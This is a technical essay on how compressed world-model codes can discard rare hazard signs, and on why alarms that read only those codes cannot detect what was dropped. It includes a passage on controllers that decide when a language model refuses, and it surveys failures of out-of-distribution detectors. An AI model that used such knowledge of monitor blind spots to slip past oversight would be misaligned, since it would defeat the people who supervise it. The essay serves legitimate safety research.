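The warehouse robot example shows where a hazard falls in the ranking. Suppose the pallet is in one of eight equally likely positions, and its current position determines its next one. Position carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, all of them predictive. One frame in a thousand also shows a frayed cable, independently of the pallet's position, and the camera will not see that cable again. Only a frayed cable can cause a fire, and it does so half the time. The target Y consists of the pallet's next position and whether a fire follows.

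This set-up is generous to the code, because the target includes fire and the designers know the true probabilities.

A flag F for "frayed" has the entropy

H(F) = −0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.0114 bits

Fire has a probability of 0.0005 and an entropy of about 0.0062 bits. Knowing the flag leaves one bit of uncertainty in one frame out of a thousand, or 0.001 bits on average. The flag's information about fire is the difference:

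I(F;fire) ≈ 0.0062 − 0.001 = 0.0052 bits

An encoder that must keep or drop each item whole keeps the position once β exceeds 1, because storing it takes 3 bits of memory and provides 3 bits of prediction. The flag takes 0.0114 bits and provides 0.0052, so the encoder keeps it only if β exceeds 0.0114/0.0052, or about 2.2. An encoder that could store a noisy version of the flag would start doing so at a slightly lower β, about 2.0, by the 1/ρ² rule. For β between 1 and 2, the optimal code therefore records the pallet's position perfectly and contains no information about the cable.

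Dropping the flag loses 0.0052 of the 3.0052 bits of predictive information, less than 0.2 per cent, but it removes all warning of fire. The code without the flag would still score above 99.8 per cent if it were judged by total predictive information.

The threshold depends little on how rare fraying is and much more on how reliably it predicts fire. If fraying appeared in one frame in a million, the flag would carry far less information about fire, but it would also take far less memory, and the threshold would be about 2.1. If a frayed cable caused a fire one time in a hundred instead of one time in two, the encoder would keep the whole flag only for β above about 114. The encoder therefore discards weak warning signs first, even if they are common.

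The encoder keeps a lasting sign more readily. If the camera were certain to get another clear view of the same cable, all 0.0114 bits would be predictive, and the encoder would keep the flag as soon as β exceeded 1. Hazards are most exposed to this kind of loss when their signs appear briefly and predict little else.

Rarity does matter when the code has a fixed number of values. With eight values, one code gives each position its own value and ignores the cable. Another merges two neighbouring positions and uses the freed value to signal any frayed cable. The first code carries 3 bits about the target and the second about 2.75, so the first scores much higher on an objective that counts bits.

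None of these figures depends on how bad a fire is, because bits don't measure how much an outcome matters. If fraying led half the time to a harmless flicker in a lamp instead of a fire, the entropies, thresholds and percentages would be the same.

### Weighting errors by harm

The obvious fix is to go back to a distortion function and score the code by the harm its errors cause. Designers can assign a very large penalty to confusing a frayed cable with a sound one, then look for the code with the lowest average penalty at a given size.

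With the two eight-value codes the calculation is short. Let a wrong guess about a pallet's position cost 1 unit, let a stop for a frayed cable also cost 1, and let a fire cost C. Assume that a stop prevents the fire. The first code always locates the pallet but never gives a warning, so its average cost is 0.0005C per frame. The second has to guess between the two merged positions in a quarter of the frames with sound cables and is wrong half the time. Including the stops, that comes to about 0.126 units per frame. The second code is better whenever

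C > 0.126/0.0005 ≈ 252

A warehouse fire surely does more harm than 252 misplaced pallets. Weighting the score by harm therefore reverses the ranking by bits, and the alarm stays in memory without any increase in memory size.

Designers can go further and forbid an error outright. *Rate-distortion Theory with Non-finite Distortion Measures* (2014) describes an extension of Shannon's theory of lossy compression to infinite penalties, which rule out certain reconstructions. If treating a frayed cable as sound carried an infinite penalty, the first code would be forbidden if fraying had any chance of occurring, however small. The second code would still be allowed because it never misses a frayed cable, though it may lose a pallet's position.

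The claim that compression discards information about rare disasters to keep everyday detail holds for codes scored by average bits, but not for compression in general. Harm weighting addresses the problem for hazards that designers know about, and it can take little memory.

The score is limited because someone has to specify the penalties. Still and colleagues observe that no universal distortion function exists, so each application has to assume one. If nobody has thought of cables, the penalty for confusing a frayed cable with a sound one is zero, and the score, like the count of bits, does not register fraying.

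Designers do not need to get the penalties for errors exactly right. If the true harm from every error is at most c times the penalty they assigned, then the true average harm is at most c times the average penalty they measured. Penalties that are ten times too low can still give useful protection. But if designers assigned zero to an error that does harm, no value of c meets this condition, and the bound does not apply.

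Designers could give extra weight to every rare detail without naming the harm, but most rare details are harmless. Storing a thousand independent flags like the one for fraying would take about 11.4 bits on average, nearly four times the memory for the pallet's position, and the designers would still need to list what to flag.

A more practical option is to penalize a broad class of errors, such as mistaking any damaged equipment for sound equipment. The code would then keep the fraying even if nobody had connected cables with fire. It might still discard a stack of dry cardboard left beside a heater, because nothing in that scene is damaged.

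## Why no compressed code can answer every later question

Designers can protect a warning sign if they know enough to penalise its loss. A code can keep whatever any later question might need, so that nobody has to foresee the hazards, but only if it never merges two inputs that actually occur.

### Inputs with the same code

Suppose an encoder gives two inputs x and x′ the same code. An alarm, a planner or a person who reads only the code then has the same evidence in both cases and must respond in the same way, or at random with the same probabilities. If x is dangerous and x′ is safe, an alarm that sounds with probability q for the shared code misses the danger with probability 1 − q and gives a false alarm with probability q:

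miss rate + false-alarm rate = (1 − q) + q = 1

A perfect alarm would have a total of 0. An alarm that ignored the camera and sounded at random would also have a total of 1, so the code is useless for this pair.

If the two inputs occur with probabilities p(x) and p(x′), the total probability of an alarm error on them is p(x)(1 − q) + p(x′)q, which is never below the smaller of p(x) and p(x′). This minimum can be low even if the alarm never detects the hazard. In the warehouse example, where one frame in a thousand shows a frayed cable, an alarm that reads the code for the pallet's position alone makes the fewest errors by never sounding, so it is right 99.9 per cent of the time but misses every frayed cable.

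Weighing the losses from stops and fires changes the best response but does not remove the constraint. As before, a stop carries a loss of 1 unit and fraying leads to a fire half the time. Suppose a fire carries a loss of 1,000 units. A robot that can see the fraying stops once in a thousand frames, for an average loss of 0.001 units per frame. A robot that has only the code can either never stop, for an average loss of 0.5 units per frame, or always stop, for a loss of 1 unit per frame. Never stopping is the better of the two, but its average loss is still 500 times that of the robot that can see the fraying.

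Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, give the lowest average loss that any method can achieve using only a given finite code. For each code value, they find the single action with the lowest average loss over all the inputs that share that value. They then add up these losses, weighted by how often each value occurs.

Li and Shen applied the formula to controllers that decide whether a language model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. One controller, for a small model called SmolLM2, received the governing policy and two on/off features of the model's internal activity. These inputs were identical for a request the model should have helped with and a request to fabricate documents. Human raters scored the responses on a scale of loss from 0 to 1. With full information, the average loss for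 the pair was 0.05. Refusing both, the best shared action, raised it to 0.31. Li and Shen picked this pair as an illustration. Over 96 test situations, merging those with identical inputs added 0.117 to the average loss with one set of features and 0.108 with another.

Checking merged inputs two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose clarification or help suits the first of three requests, clarification or refusal suits the second, and help or refusal suits the third. Each pair shares a suitable action, but no action suits all three. Li and Shen proved that the smallest conflicting groups never have more members than there are actions. An alarm that is either on or off has only two actions, so checking pairs is enough.

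If a decision among three actions is known in advance, a code needs at most three values, one for each action. It is harder for one code to serve many decisions. A code that sorts N possible inputs into K groups can perfectly answer only 2^K of the 2^N yes-or-no questions about the input. The warehouse has eight pallet positions and two cable conditions, which makes 16 inputs and 65,536 questions. The position code has eight groups, so it can answer 256 of them. Any code that merges even one pair of inputs can answer at most half of the questions.

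### No Free Generalization

A code that merges inputs may still carry partial information about the label that separates them. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, proved a result that sounds stronger, under the name No Free Generalization. If X is discrete and the code T does not keep all the information about it, so that I(X;T) < H(X), then there is a label Y for which

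I(Y;X) > I(Y;T) = 0

The observation carries information about this label and the code carries none. For an encoder without randomness, the proof constructs Y as follows:

1. Choose Y to be independent of T but such that T and Y together determine X. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved that this is always possible when T is discrete. One way is to imagine a ruler of length 1 for each code value, on which every input with that code has a stretch as long as its probability given the code. Let Y be a random point in the stretch that belongs to the actual input. Whatever the code value, Y is equally likely to fall anywhere on the ruler, so T carries no information about Y. But anyone who knows T knows which ruler to use, and can read X from Y.
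2. Since T and Y determine X, together they carry all H(X) bits about it. T is a function of X and independent of Y, so it supplies I(X;T) of those bits.
3. The rest must come from Y. Therefore I(Y;X) = H(X) − I(X;T), which is greater than zero.

The hidden label therefore carries exactly as many bits about the input as the encoder discarded. According to *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* (2026), a suitable Y also exists for continuous variables, so the first step does not require discrete ones.

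Federici and colleagues also state the theorem for encoders that add random noise, but it can fail for such encoders. Let X be a fair coin toss, and let the code report it wrongly 10 per cent of the time. The code carries about 0.53 of the toss's one bit of information, so by the theorem a fully hidden label should exist. Suppose a label has probability a after heads and b after tails. Its probability is then 0.9a + 0.1b if the code reports heads and 0.1a + 0.9b if it reports tails. The label is fully hidden only if these are equal, which requires a = b, but then the label is unrelated to the toss. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (2017) contains a similar result for Gaussian variables. Noise of this kind makes every label harder to read but doesn't hide any of them completely.

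### A test on three inputs

A small example shows the kind of label the proof produces. Let X be 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let the code record only whether X is 1. The code keeps 0.918 of X's 1.585 bits of entropy and discards the other 0.667.

When the code is "yes", the whole ruler belongs to 1. When it is "no", the left half belongs to 2 and the right half to 3. We only need to record which half the point falls in, so the hidden label is "left" if X is 2 and "right" if X is 3, and a coin toss chooses between them if X is 1. Both labels are equally likely whichever code the encoder gives, and the label carries 1 − 1/3 = 0.667 bits about X, as the proof requires.

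The example needs the coin toss because the code does not fully hide any property of the observation X itself. A label computed from X alone has one fixed value when X is 1. To be independent of the code, it would need that same value when X is 2 or 3, so it would never vary.

A random label could describe a hazard that involves chance, such as a harm with probability 1 in state 2, 0 in state 3 and exactly 0.5 in state 1. But the exact balance at 0.5 is contrived. If the probability in state 1 were 0.4, the code would carry some information about the harm.

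The elementary argument does not require this balance. "Is X equal to 2?" is a simple question about the input, but the code determines the answer only when X is 1. The code keeps about 0.25 of the 0.92 bits in the answer, and the best guess from it is wrong a third of the time. This argument is more useful in practice because it concerns a property that a camera could record.

A code can completely hide some properties of the observation even without added randomness. In the warehouse, fraying is independent of the pallet's position, so the position code carries no information about fraying. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) proved a general version of this in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* If an input has two independent parts and the training target depends only on the first, a minimal sufficient code contains zero bits about the second. This is because such a code holds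 nothing beyond the target, which is independent of the second part. Their theorem identifies which information is lost, whereas No Free Generalization guarantees only that some information is lost.

### When one source is better for every decision

A source that carries more bits of information does not always lead to better decisions about hazards. In 1953 David Blackwell showed that one source is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when someone could reproduce the second by adding noise to the output of the first. Merging several outputs into one counts as adding noise.

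*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives the easy half of the proof. If adding noise to the first source produces the second, whoever has the first can add that noise and then decide exactly as the holder of the second would, so the first source is never worse. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if no added noise turns the first source into the second, the second is better for some decision problem.

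An encoder's code merges some inputs or adds noise to them, so decisions based on the code can never be better on average than the best decisions based on the input itself. The code is equally good for every decision only if the exact input can be recovered from it. If two inputs with positive probability share the same code, that recovery is impossible, and the code will be worse than the input for at least one decision problem.

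A compressed code's failure can still be small. In *Le Cam meets LeCun*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2014) proved that a code serves all later decision problems, whatever they turn out to be, to within a given tolerance if and only if a decoder can reconstruct the input from it with a correspondingly small probability of error. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible increase in average loss equals the lowest achievable probability of a reconstruction error, and it occurs when the task is to reconstruct the input.

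For the three-input code, that figure is 1/3. For the warehouse's position code it is only 0.001, because a decoder that always guesses "sound cable" is wrong in one frame out of a thousand. If no mistake can lose more than 1 unit, this small code performs, on average, within 0.001 units of full information on every question about the frame, including questions nobody has thought of.

However, the bound grows in proportion to the largest loss. If the largest loss is 1,000 units, the bound is 1 unit, and the robot that could not see fraying lost 0.499 units, about half of that. The bound also guarantees almost nothing for real camera images, because they contain too much fine detail to be reconstructed exactly from a small code.

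Rauh and colleagues also show that a source with more bits can lead to worse decisions. In one example, there are three possible states, and an agent earns 1 point for choosing the first action in state 1 or the second action in state 2. Its choice doesn't matter in state 0. One source carries about 0.31 bits about the state and allows an average of 0.5 points. Another carries about 0.66 bits but allows only 0.375, because much of its information identifies state 0. A designer who replaces a code with one that holds more bits can therefore make a hazard harder to avoid. The change is guaranteed to do no harm only if the old code can be computed from the new one, perhaps with added noise.

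### Detail that training never included

The bottleneck objective weights each input by its probability in the training distribution, so an input that never occurs there contributes nothing to the score. Two encoders that agree on every training input get the same score, even if they differ on all other inputs. The formula for the optimal code doesn't determine how to encode those other inputs either, because it depends on the forecast for each input, and the training distribution doesn't define a forecast for an input with probability zero.

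The argument about hazards depends heavily on whether the recordings contain the warning sign. If they include frayed cables but fraying never helped any prediction, the objective penalises the memory used to store it, as with the cables that carried no current. Achille and Soatto proved that a sufficient code can carry at most I(X;T) − I(X;Y) bits about any detail that is independent of the target, so compressing the code until that difference is zero also removes the detail.

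If the recordings contain no frayed cables, the objective does not determine what the encoder will do when the first one appears. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (2019) gives an extreme example. In a task with two equally common classes, an encoder could simply output the correct class for every training input. Its code is one bit long, keeps all the information about the class and achieves the best possible result on the training data, yet the encoder could do anything with a new input. Published guarantees for bottleneck codes avoid this problem only by requiring enormous samples. The required sample size grows with the square of a constant larger than one divided by the rarest input's probability. If the rarest input occurs once in a million frames, that square is more than a trillion. With that much data, training would have covered practically every possible input.

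In practice, a network's architecture and chance determine which details it keeps when the training objective does not. Achille and Soatto note that some standard components of image networks make them insensitive to small shifts and deformations. A bolt that has moved slightly out of place could therefore disappear from the code, whatever the recordings contained. But a network that has learned to detect edges to find pallets may well respond to loose strands of wire, although nobody trained it to.

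### From a lost label to a real hazard

A critic can accept every theorem above and still not be worried, because the theorems establish only that a compressed code fails on some question. Most of the 65,536 questions about the warehouse are arbitrary lists. Nobody will need to know, for example, whether the frame shows either a pallet in position 2 with a sound cable or one in position 7 with a frayed cable. Van Rooyen and Williamson write of their own result that, in practice, a code need not serve every decision problem, which leaves the question of which ones to consider.

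Defenders of the argument can reply that this question is hard to answer beforehand. The 2012 review *Representation Learning* noted that it is often difficult to determine in advance which variations in the data will matter for a task. But that doesn't make all questions equally likely to matter. Physical hazards mostly work through heat, weight, motion or electricity, which also affect much of what a robot has to predict, so signs of a hazard probably overlap with useful detail far more than an arbitrary list of inputs would. No theorem in this section gives the size of that overlap.

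Applying the theorem to a real hazard first requires showing that a particular encoder merges particular inputs. Most codes are lists of real numbers, and two different images almost never produce identical lists, so the test is whether the difference between the lists is large enough to survive noise and rounding. Failing to read a hazard from the code does not prove that the information is missing. In one of Li and Shen's tests, on the language model Qwen2.5, a trained controller's average loss was about 0.13 higher than with full information. Missing information accounted for 0.060 of this, the restricted form of the controller's rules for 0.047, and imperfect fitting for 0.022.

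The hazard must also be present in some of the merged inputs and absent from others, call for different actions in the two cases, and matter enough in use. Suppose that, among inputs with the same code, dangerous ones occur with probability a and safe ones with probability b. If a miss has a loss of C and a false alarm has a loss of 1, merging them adds the smaller of aC and b to the average loss. All three quantities describe the world where the robot works, not its training recordings. Nobody can provide a or C in advance for an unforeseen hazard.

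Researchers could use past surprises to estimate how often a compressed code loses the warning signs of real hazards, which the theorems cannot do. They could collect accidents that designers of similar machines had failed to anticipate, train an encoder on data without them, and count how often the warning signs can still be read from its code. The resulting rate would apply to future hazards only if they resemble past ones. Yang and colleagues give a reason for caution with their example of a dataset of diseases, which would contain no future diseases if someone compiled it today.

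## Why a monitor that reads the code cannot detect what the code left out

Engineers who suspect that a code lacks some warning signs could add an alarm, a separate program that monitors the world model and stops the robot when something looks wrong. The code is a convenient input because the encoder has already computed it and it is much smaller than a camera frame. But an alarm that reads only the code has the same reduced evidence as the planner.

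### How much an alarm can learn from a code

Let W be 1 when a hazard is present and 0 when it is absent. The encoder computes the code T from the observation X, and the alarm computes its output A from T. Applying the data processing inequality to both steps gives

I(A;W) ≤ I(T;W) ≤ I(X;W)

If the code T carries no information about the hazard, neither does the alarm A computed from it. The alarm is then equally likely to sound whether or not the hazard is present, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to 1. The two rates also add up to 1 for a dangerous and a safe input that share a code. The data processing inequality holds for every way of computing A from T, so a larger network or a different scoring rule cannot help.

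Alarms based on prediction error have the same limit. In a system like LeWorldModel, an alarm could compare the predicted code with the code of the frame that arrives, and go off when the two are far apart. If the encoder gives frayed and intact cables the same code, the prediction error is the same for both, so the alarm can't detect the fraying. Monitoring a longer sequence of codes helps only if the hazard changes at least one of them. For example, the alarm might respond to smoke if the encoder represents smoke, but only after the fire has started.

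None of this applies to an alarm with another source of information, such as the camera frame, a heat sensor or a second encoder with different training.

### From missing bits to a minimum error rate

A code will often carry a little information about a hazard, so it helps to know how much an alarm needs. Fano's inequality, which dates from the early 1950s, gives a minimum. If W has K possible values and Ŵ is a guess that is wrong with probability P, then

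H(W|Ŵ) ≤ H₂(P) + P log₂(K − 1)

where H₂(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the two terms as two steps in resolving the uncertainty that remains after the guess. The first step is to ask whether the guess was right, which is worth H₂(P) bits. If it was wrong, K − 1 values remain, and finding the true one takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits.

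An alarm has only two values to choose between, so a wrong guess immediately reveals the right answer and the second term is zero. Combining the result with the data processing inequality gives

H₂(P) ≥ H(W) − I(T;W)

Suppose that engineers test the alarm on a set of inputs of which half contain the hazard. Then H(W) is one bit, and P is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. The inequality gives these minimum values:

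| Information in the code about the hazard | Lowest possible average of miss and false-alarm rates |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.01 bits | 44% |
| 0.1 bits | 32% |
| 0.5 bits | 11% |
| 0.9 bits | 1.3% |

An alarm that misses 5 per cent of hazards and has a 5 per cent false alarm rate needs a code with at least 0.71 bits. Conversely, the best possible alarm in this balanced test has an average error of at most half the missing information, or (1 − I(T;W))/2. A code with 0.9 bits therefore allows an alarm with an average error of 5 per cent or less, although engineers still have to find it.

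The balanced test matters because Fano's inequality gives only a weak bound for rare hazards if they appear in the test set at their natural frequency. For a code with no information about the frayed cable, the inequality gives a minimum error rate of only 0.1 per cent, which an alarm that never sounds already achieves. Balancing the test set avoids this problem without changing the miss rate or the false-alarm rate, since engineers measure misses only on frames with the frayed cable and false alarms only on frames without it.

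Fano's inequality also sets a minimum average error rate for many alarms that share one code. Suppose a scene has a thousand independent details, each present half the time, and engineers want an alarm for each. A 128-bit code, the size of the 8-token code, can hold an average of only 0.128 bits about each detail, so the alarms' average error rate is at least 29 per cent. Real warning signs are much rarer and take fewer bits to store, so a code of that size could do better with them.

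### What statisticians use to check a model

Statisticians encounter the same limit when they ask whether a model is right. If s is a sufficient statistic for a parameter θ, the probability of the data x splits into two factors:

p(x|θ) = g(x|s) p(s|θ)

Only the second factor depends on θ, so someone estimating θ can ignore the first. But the first factor, g, describes how the rest of the data should look for a given value of s if the model is correct. Comparing the data with g therefore checks the model, and this requires the part of the data that s omits.

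For example, suppose ten coin tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. If the tosses are independent, all 252 sequences with five heads are equally likely, whatever the coin's bias. Only two of them alternate perfectly, so the alternation is a good reason to doubt that the tosses are independent. Someone who kept only the number of heads would see five out of ten and have no reason for doubt.

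*Lack of confidence in ABC model choice* (Robert, Cornuet and colleagues, 2011) found that this loss can ruin a comparison between two models. The paper examines approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), a method that simulates data from each model and counts how often the summary of the simulated data comes close to the summary of the real data. Its simplest case compares two models of count data, the Poisson and the geometric.

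Suppose a warehouse records how many times a robot stops unexpectedly in each of ten shifts. In the Poisson model, stops happen independently at a steady rate. In the geometric model, the counts are more uneven, with many quiet shifts and a few bad ones, as an intermittent fault might produce. In both models, the total number of stops is a sufficient statistic for the unknown rate.

The models differ in how they distribute a given total. In the Poisson model each stop is equally likely to fall in any shift, independently of the others. In the geometric model every list of counts with the same total is equally likely. Let g₁ and g₂ be the probabilities of the actual list, given its total, under the Poisson and geometric models. Statisticians compare models with a Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one model divided by its probability under the other, where each probability is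 an average over the possible rates. Robert and his co-authors show that

Bayes factor from the full list = (g₁/g₂) × Bayes factor from the total

With the weights that they give to the possible rates, two records of ten stops come out as follows:

| Stops in each of ten shifts | Bayes factor from the total | Bayes factor from the full list |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.47 | 12.3 |
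| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.47 | 0.17 |

The first list favours the Poisson model by about 12 to 1, and the second favours the geometric model by about 6 to 1. The total cannot distinguish the two lists and barely favours either model.

A longer record does not help. Robert and colleagues proved that the Bayes factor from the total approaches a fixed number as the record grows, whichever model is right. That number is also about 1.47 if the average is one stop per shift. But the Bayes factor from the full list comes to favour the correct model more and more strongly. In simulated records of 50 counts, the two Bayes factors had no visible relation.

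Summaries that are not sufficient can still work well in practice. Robert and his co-authors also compared ABC with a method that uses the full data, on simulated genetic data from populations with two possible histories. With 24 summaries, the two methods rarely disagreed about which history was more likely. With 15 summaries, they disagreed in 12 per cent of cases, and in a more complex problem they disagreed in 26 per cent. But when the researchers simulated far more genetic data for the complex problem, ABC chose the correct history every time.

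### Choosing a summary that can tell models apart

A designer who knows the rival model can often repair a summary. In the example of the robot's stops, it is enough to keep the product of the factorials of the counts alongside the total. Barnes, Filippi and colleagues (2018), in *Considerate Approaches to Achieving Sufficiency for ABC model selection*, accept the warning about insufficient summaries but propose a general remedy. They search a pool of candidate statistics for a small subset that loses as little information as possible about the parameters and about which model is right.

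The choice of statistics can matter more than their number. *Likelihood-free Model Choice* (Marin, Pudlo and colleagues, 2015) describes a test between a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, with the variance of both set to 1. When the summaries were the mean, median and variance, the estimated probability of the normal model settled at around 0.5 to 0.6 as the sample grew, whichever distribution the data came from. When the only summary was the median absolute deviation, the probability moved close to 1 for normal data and close to 0 for Laplace data.

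This summary works because it measures the typical distance of an observation from the centre, which is about 0.67 for the normal distribution and 0.49 for the Laplace. The other three summaries have the same expected values under both models if the centres are the same. Marin and colleagues report that, in general, the expected values of the summary under the two models must not overlap for ABC to find the right model with enough data.

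A designer needs to know both models to use this condition. An unforeseen hazard is like a rival model that nobody has written down, so nobody can check whether the summary would distinguish it from normal operation. The designer can only keep more data than the task requires and hope the extra data includes something useful.

### Two learned statistics or four

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, tested the effect of a surplus. In their system, one network reduces a data set to a few summary numbers, and a second estimates unknown parameters from them. As in LeWorldModel, an extra term in the training loss pushes these numbers towards a bell-shaped distribution. The alarm score measures how much the distribution of summaries for new data differs from that for data resembling the training data.

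In the simplest experiment, each data set contains 100 points in a plane, scattered around an unknown centre, and the task is to estimate that centre. Two numbers, the averages of the points' coordinates, are sufficient. The researchers trained one version of the system with two learned summaries and another with four. They then gave both versions data that violated the assumptions used in training.

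The alarm score rose in both the two-number and four-number versions when the centres came from a different distribution. The two-number version's score did not rise when the points had the wrong spread around their centre, or when noise from another distribution replaced some of them, although the replaced points left a visible trace in a plot of the summaries. The four-number version's score rose for both of these faults.

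If the two learned numbers are close to the averages, arithmetic explains why the monitor fails to detect a wrong spread. The variance of an average across data sets is the variance of the centres plus one hundredth of the variance of the points. Both variances are 1 in training, so the total is 1.01. Quadrupling the variance of the points raises the total only to 1.04, while quadrupling the variance of the centres raises it to 4.01. Robert and colleagues proved a matching result for model choice. If two normal models differ only in the known variance of their observations, the Bayes factor computed from the average tends to 1 as data accumulate, so it doesn't help choose between them.

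Under a wrong spread or added noise, the version with two summaries still estimated the centre fairly well, while the version with four, which could detect the fault, made larger errors. Schmitt and colleagues say only that this might suggest a trade-off between detecting a fault and estimating accurately despite it. One likely cause is that the second network read all four numbers, and under a fault the extra ones took values absent from its training data. If so, a designer could avoid the trade-off by sending the extra numbers to the alarm and only the two necessary ones to the estimator.

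A code with many more summaries than its task needs can reveal changes it wasn't designed to detect. In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to infer handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4, using a code of 64 summaries. The alarm score was 0.02 for new images of those digits and between 3.5 and 5.7 for the digits 5 to 9, which were not in the training data. Enough of the unfamiliar digits' shape reached the summaries to raise the score.

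### Label blindness

Research on image recognition provides larger tests of alarms that read codes. Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input is of a kind absent from the training data. Researchers often measure it with FPR@95 (false-positive rate at 95 per cent), which is the percentage of unfamiliar inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. "Positive" here means "familiar", so for an alarm FPR@95 is the miss rate when the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. A perfect detector scores 0 and a random one scores 95.

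Yang and colleagues proved that a minimal sufficient code drops any part of the input that is independent of the part its training task uses, which implies that some detectors must fail. They call this failure label blindness because it affects networks that learn without labels when the labels that matter later depend on the dropped part.

For example, a network might learn from unlabelled photographs of faces by recognising altered copies of the same photograph. It could do this by encoding the shape of the face and ignoring its expression. If shape and expression are independent, the minimal code has no information about expression, so the detector cannot flag an unfamiliar expression. Yang and his co-authors also prove that choosing different expressions for the training set makes no difference. Because shape and expression are independent, selecting photographs by expression changes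 neither the distribution of face shapes nor the training task.

Many benchmarks hide this weakness because they take familiar and unfamiliar images from different collections, which differ in many ways besides the label. Yang and his co-authors therefore used a single collection at a time. They trained on three quarters of its classes and tested whether detectors noticed images from the remaining quarter. With this split, the same face can appear with both a familiar and an unfamiliar expression. The three collections contained 7 facial expressions, 196 types of car and 101 types of food. These were the values of FPR@95, in per cent:

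| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a classifier trained with labels | 88.2 | 88.8 | 81.1 |
| Code trained to match altered copies of an image | 95.0 | 94.0 | 91.6 |
| Code trained to recognise how an image was rotated | 95.8 | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| Errors in redrawing hidden parts of an image | 94.2 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| CLIPN, a detector pretrained on captioned images | 97.5 | 56.6 | 53.9 |

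The three detectors trained without labels or captions performed close to randomly, though they did slightly better on food. Labels helped, but a detector using the classifier's confidence still missed more than 80 per cent of unfamiliar images. CLIPN did much better on cars and food. Yang and his co-authors explain that its pretraining captions often name car models and kinds of food, while a caption about anger may belong to a picture of a fist. CLIPN's success therefore depended on whether its pretraining happened to cover the relevant distinction.

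Other results show how much this failure depends on the independence condition. On two collections of everyday objects and animals, the code trained to match altered copies gave decent results even with this kind of split, probably because matching the copies required some of the same features that distinguish the classes. It also did well when the unfamiliar images were of a completely different kind. Yang and his co-authors accept that detectors trained without labels are useful when their training task is closely related to the labels.

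Most world models also learn without labels, so a monitor that reads their codes should be better at detecting hazards whose signs help predict the next observation than hazards whose signs are independent of it.

### Domain feature collapse

Labels do not remove the problem if all the training data come from one domain. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) considers, for example, a classifier trained only on medical scans. Every training image is a scan, so the features that mark an image as a scan do not help distinguish the classes. The paper's theorem states that if these domain features are independent of the features that determine the class, a minimal sufficient code for the class contains no information about the domain features. A detector that reads the code might then accept an image that is not a scan.

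The experiments used 11 collections, including satellite photographs, pictures of food and microscope images of colon tissue. For a network trained on colon tissue, a detector based on the classifier's confidence had an average FPR@95 of 53.0 per cent over eight outside collections. The abstract gives 53 per cent as the result for handwritten digits, but the detailed results give 38.2 per cent for digits alone. The detector accepted 96.1 per cent of texture photographs but only 3.3 per cent of chest X-rays.

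These figures are poor for such an easy task, but they show that the code still contained some information about whether an image was from outside. In a balanced test, a detector with a miss rate of 53 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent provides about 0.18 bits of this information, so the code must contain at least that much. Another detector, which measured distances between the network's internal features, missed only 12.5 per cent of the outside images, so those features contained at least 0.58 bits, much of which the confidence score had missed.

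A comparison with a pretrained network gives better evidence that narrow training does damage. DINOv2 is an image network trained on a very large and varied set of pictures. Yang, Kar and colleagues used its features to compare each new image with its nearest neighbours in the training set. Averaged over ten of the collections, this detector missed 0.9 per cent of images from other domains. After they trained the network further on each collection's classes, the same kind of detector missed 25.4 per cent. However, the extra training helped with unfamiliar classes from the same domain, where the miss rate fell from 79.7 to 61.9 per cent.

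Their remedy combines the two sets of features:

1. The unchanged pretrained network compares the new image with the training images. It rejects the image if it is farther from its nearest neighbours than 99 per cent of the training images are from theirs.
2. If the image passes, a second detector examines the features of the network trained on the narrow task.

This two-stage detector missed 3.2 per cent of images from other domains and 65.2 per cent of images from unfamiliar classes in the same domain. The first stage can work because it reads the image itself, so it is not limited by the data processing inequality for the classifier's code. But it depends on a clean training set. In the eleventh collection, of rocks, a few odd training images, such as a marble countertop, made the threshold too loose, and a two-stage detector still missed 52.5 per cent of outside images.

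The remedy would do little for the frayed cable. A picture of the cable still looks like the familiar warehouse, so it would probably pass the first stage. The second stage would then have a task similar to detecting unfamiliar classes in the same domain, where every detector in the summary of results had an average miss rate of at least 59.9 per cent.

### Information that the alarm does not find

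An alarm can also fail when the code does contain the warning sign. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, try to separate this kind of failure from a lack of information. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to tell the two apart. A real detector has no examples of unfamiliar images, so the classifier's performance estimates the best that any detector could do with those features.

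Sometimes the features themselves are inadequate. On a difficult set of photographs, a classifier using features from even the largest DINOv2 network ranked a familiar image as stranger than an unfamiliar one in more than 5 per cent of pairs. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but their classifier could draw only flat boundaries between the two groups, so a more flexible one might do better. Familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped far more in the features of a small network that they trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. A detector using those features to spot dogs ranked pairs correctly 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

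Ordinary detectors did worse than the classifier with inside knowledge, and much of the gap came from irrelevant features. A detector that measures distance in the whole code counts many differences unrelated to the unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues restricted one such detector to the most useful directions in the code, its ranking accuracy rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, so someone who does not know what the hazard looks like cannot choose the directions in advance.

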